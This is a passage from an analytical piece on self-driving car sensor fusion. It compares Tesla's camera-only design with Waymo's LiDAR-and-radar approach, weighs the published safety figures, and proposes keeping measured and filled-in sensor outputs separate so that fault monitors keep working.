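The experiments described earlier partly support Musk's argument, since false data from one sensor can make a fused system perform worse than it would without that sensor. In those tests, however, the false data came from darkened cameras, and the LiDAR was intact. Removing the LiDAR would have ended the conflict between the sensors but left the car with the bad images. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a similar situation, in which cameras lose visibility and the car has no other kind of sensor to check the images against.

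Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, set out the opposing view in a talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he argues that with weaker sensing, safety stops improving too early for a car that has to be much safer than a human driver. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the LiDAR clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a branch covered a sensor and the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Mathews (2025) reports in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard engineering, also considers LiDAR and radar important to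 safety "under all conditions".

Dolgov also said that the sensors are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder, and a network fuses the results into one view. This design differs from Mobileye's separate channels, and it doesn't by itself answer Musk's question. If the network resolves contradictions internally, engineers still need outputs from before the fusion to see that the sensors disagreed.

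Waymo's main evidence is its safety record. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Electrek reports that Tesla has logged only 380,000 driverless miles in about a year. It also calculates from Tesla's data that the company's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car.

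These figures make it hard to argue that a car with many sensors can't be safe, but they don't isolate the effect of the sensors. The companies differ in their software, maps, training data and service areas. Waymo published the analysis of its own cars. Its safety hub uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison is of little use for judging safety on highways. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Tesla's driverless mileage is too small to show how often its cars would cause severe crashes, which are rare. A better test would run the same car's recordings through its software with and without LiDAR and radar, after training each version for the sensors it has. Neither company's published figures come from such a test.

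### Keeping measured and filled-in outputs apart

Whichever sensors a car has, its designers can prevent repairs from disabling the checks. The first measure is to keep sending the monitor the suspect camera's raw readings, even if the detector needs a filled-in view to work well. If low sun caused the problem, the residual will return to normal once the car turns away, and the system can start using the camera again.

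Keeping raw readings also protects against blaming the wrong sensor. Suppose A is compromised and the system predicts C's output from A. The prediction will differ from C's actual reading, and the system may conclude C is faulty. If it then overwrites C's correct reading with the prediction, it destroys evidence against A.

The second measure is to mark every filled-in output and record which sensors it came from. A label might read "red, filled in, from A, 0.1 seconds old". The mark should reach the detector and the planner as well as the monitor, so they can adjust their confidence. Feature fusion keeps no such record, so engineers would have to store each camera's features before they enter the shared grid, or run a small separate detector on each camera. Either option would require extra memory or computation.

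The third is to exclude filled-in outputs from votes, residual tests, and the sensor count used to calculate how many faults the system can tolerate. If only three of five cameras still provide measurements, the car has less protection and may need to slow down, even if its display shows five complete views. Engineers should also keep filled-in outputs out of the data that update the prediction network, so that it doesn't train on its own predictions.

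Stored marks are useful after a crash too. Investigators could then establish whether the car had measured an empty lane or filled one in.
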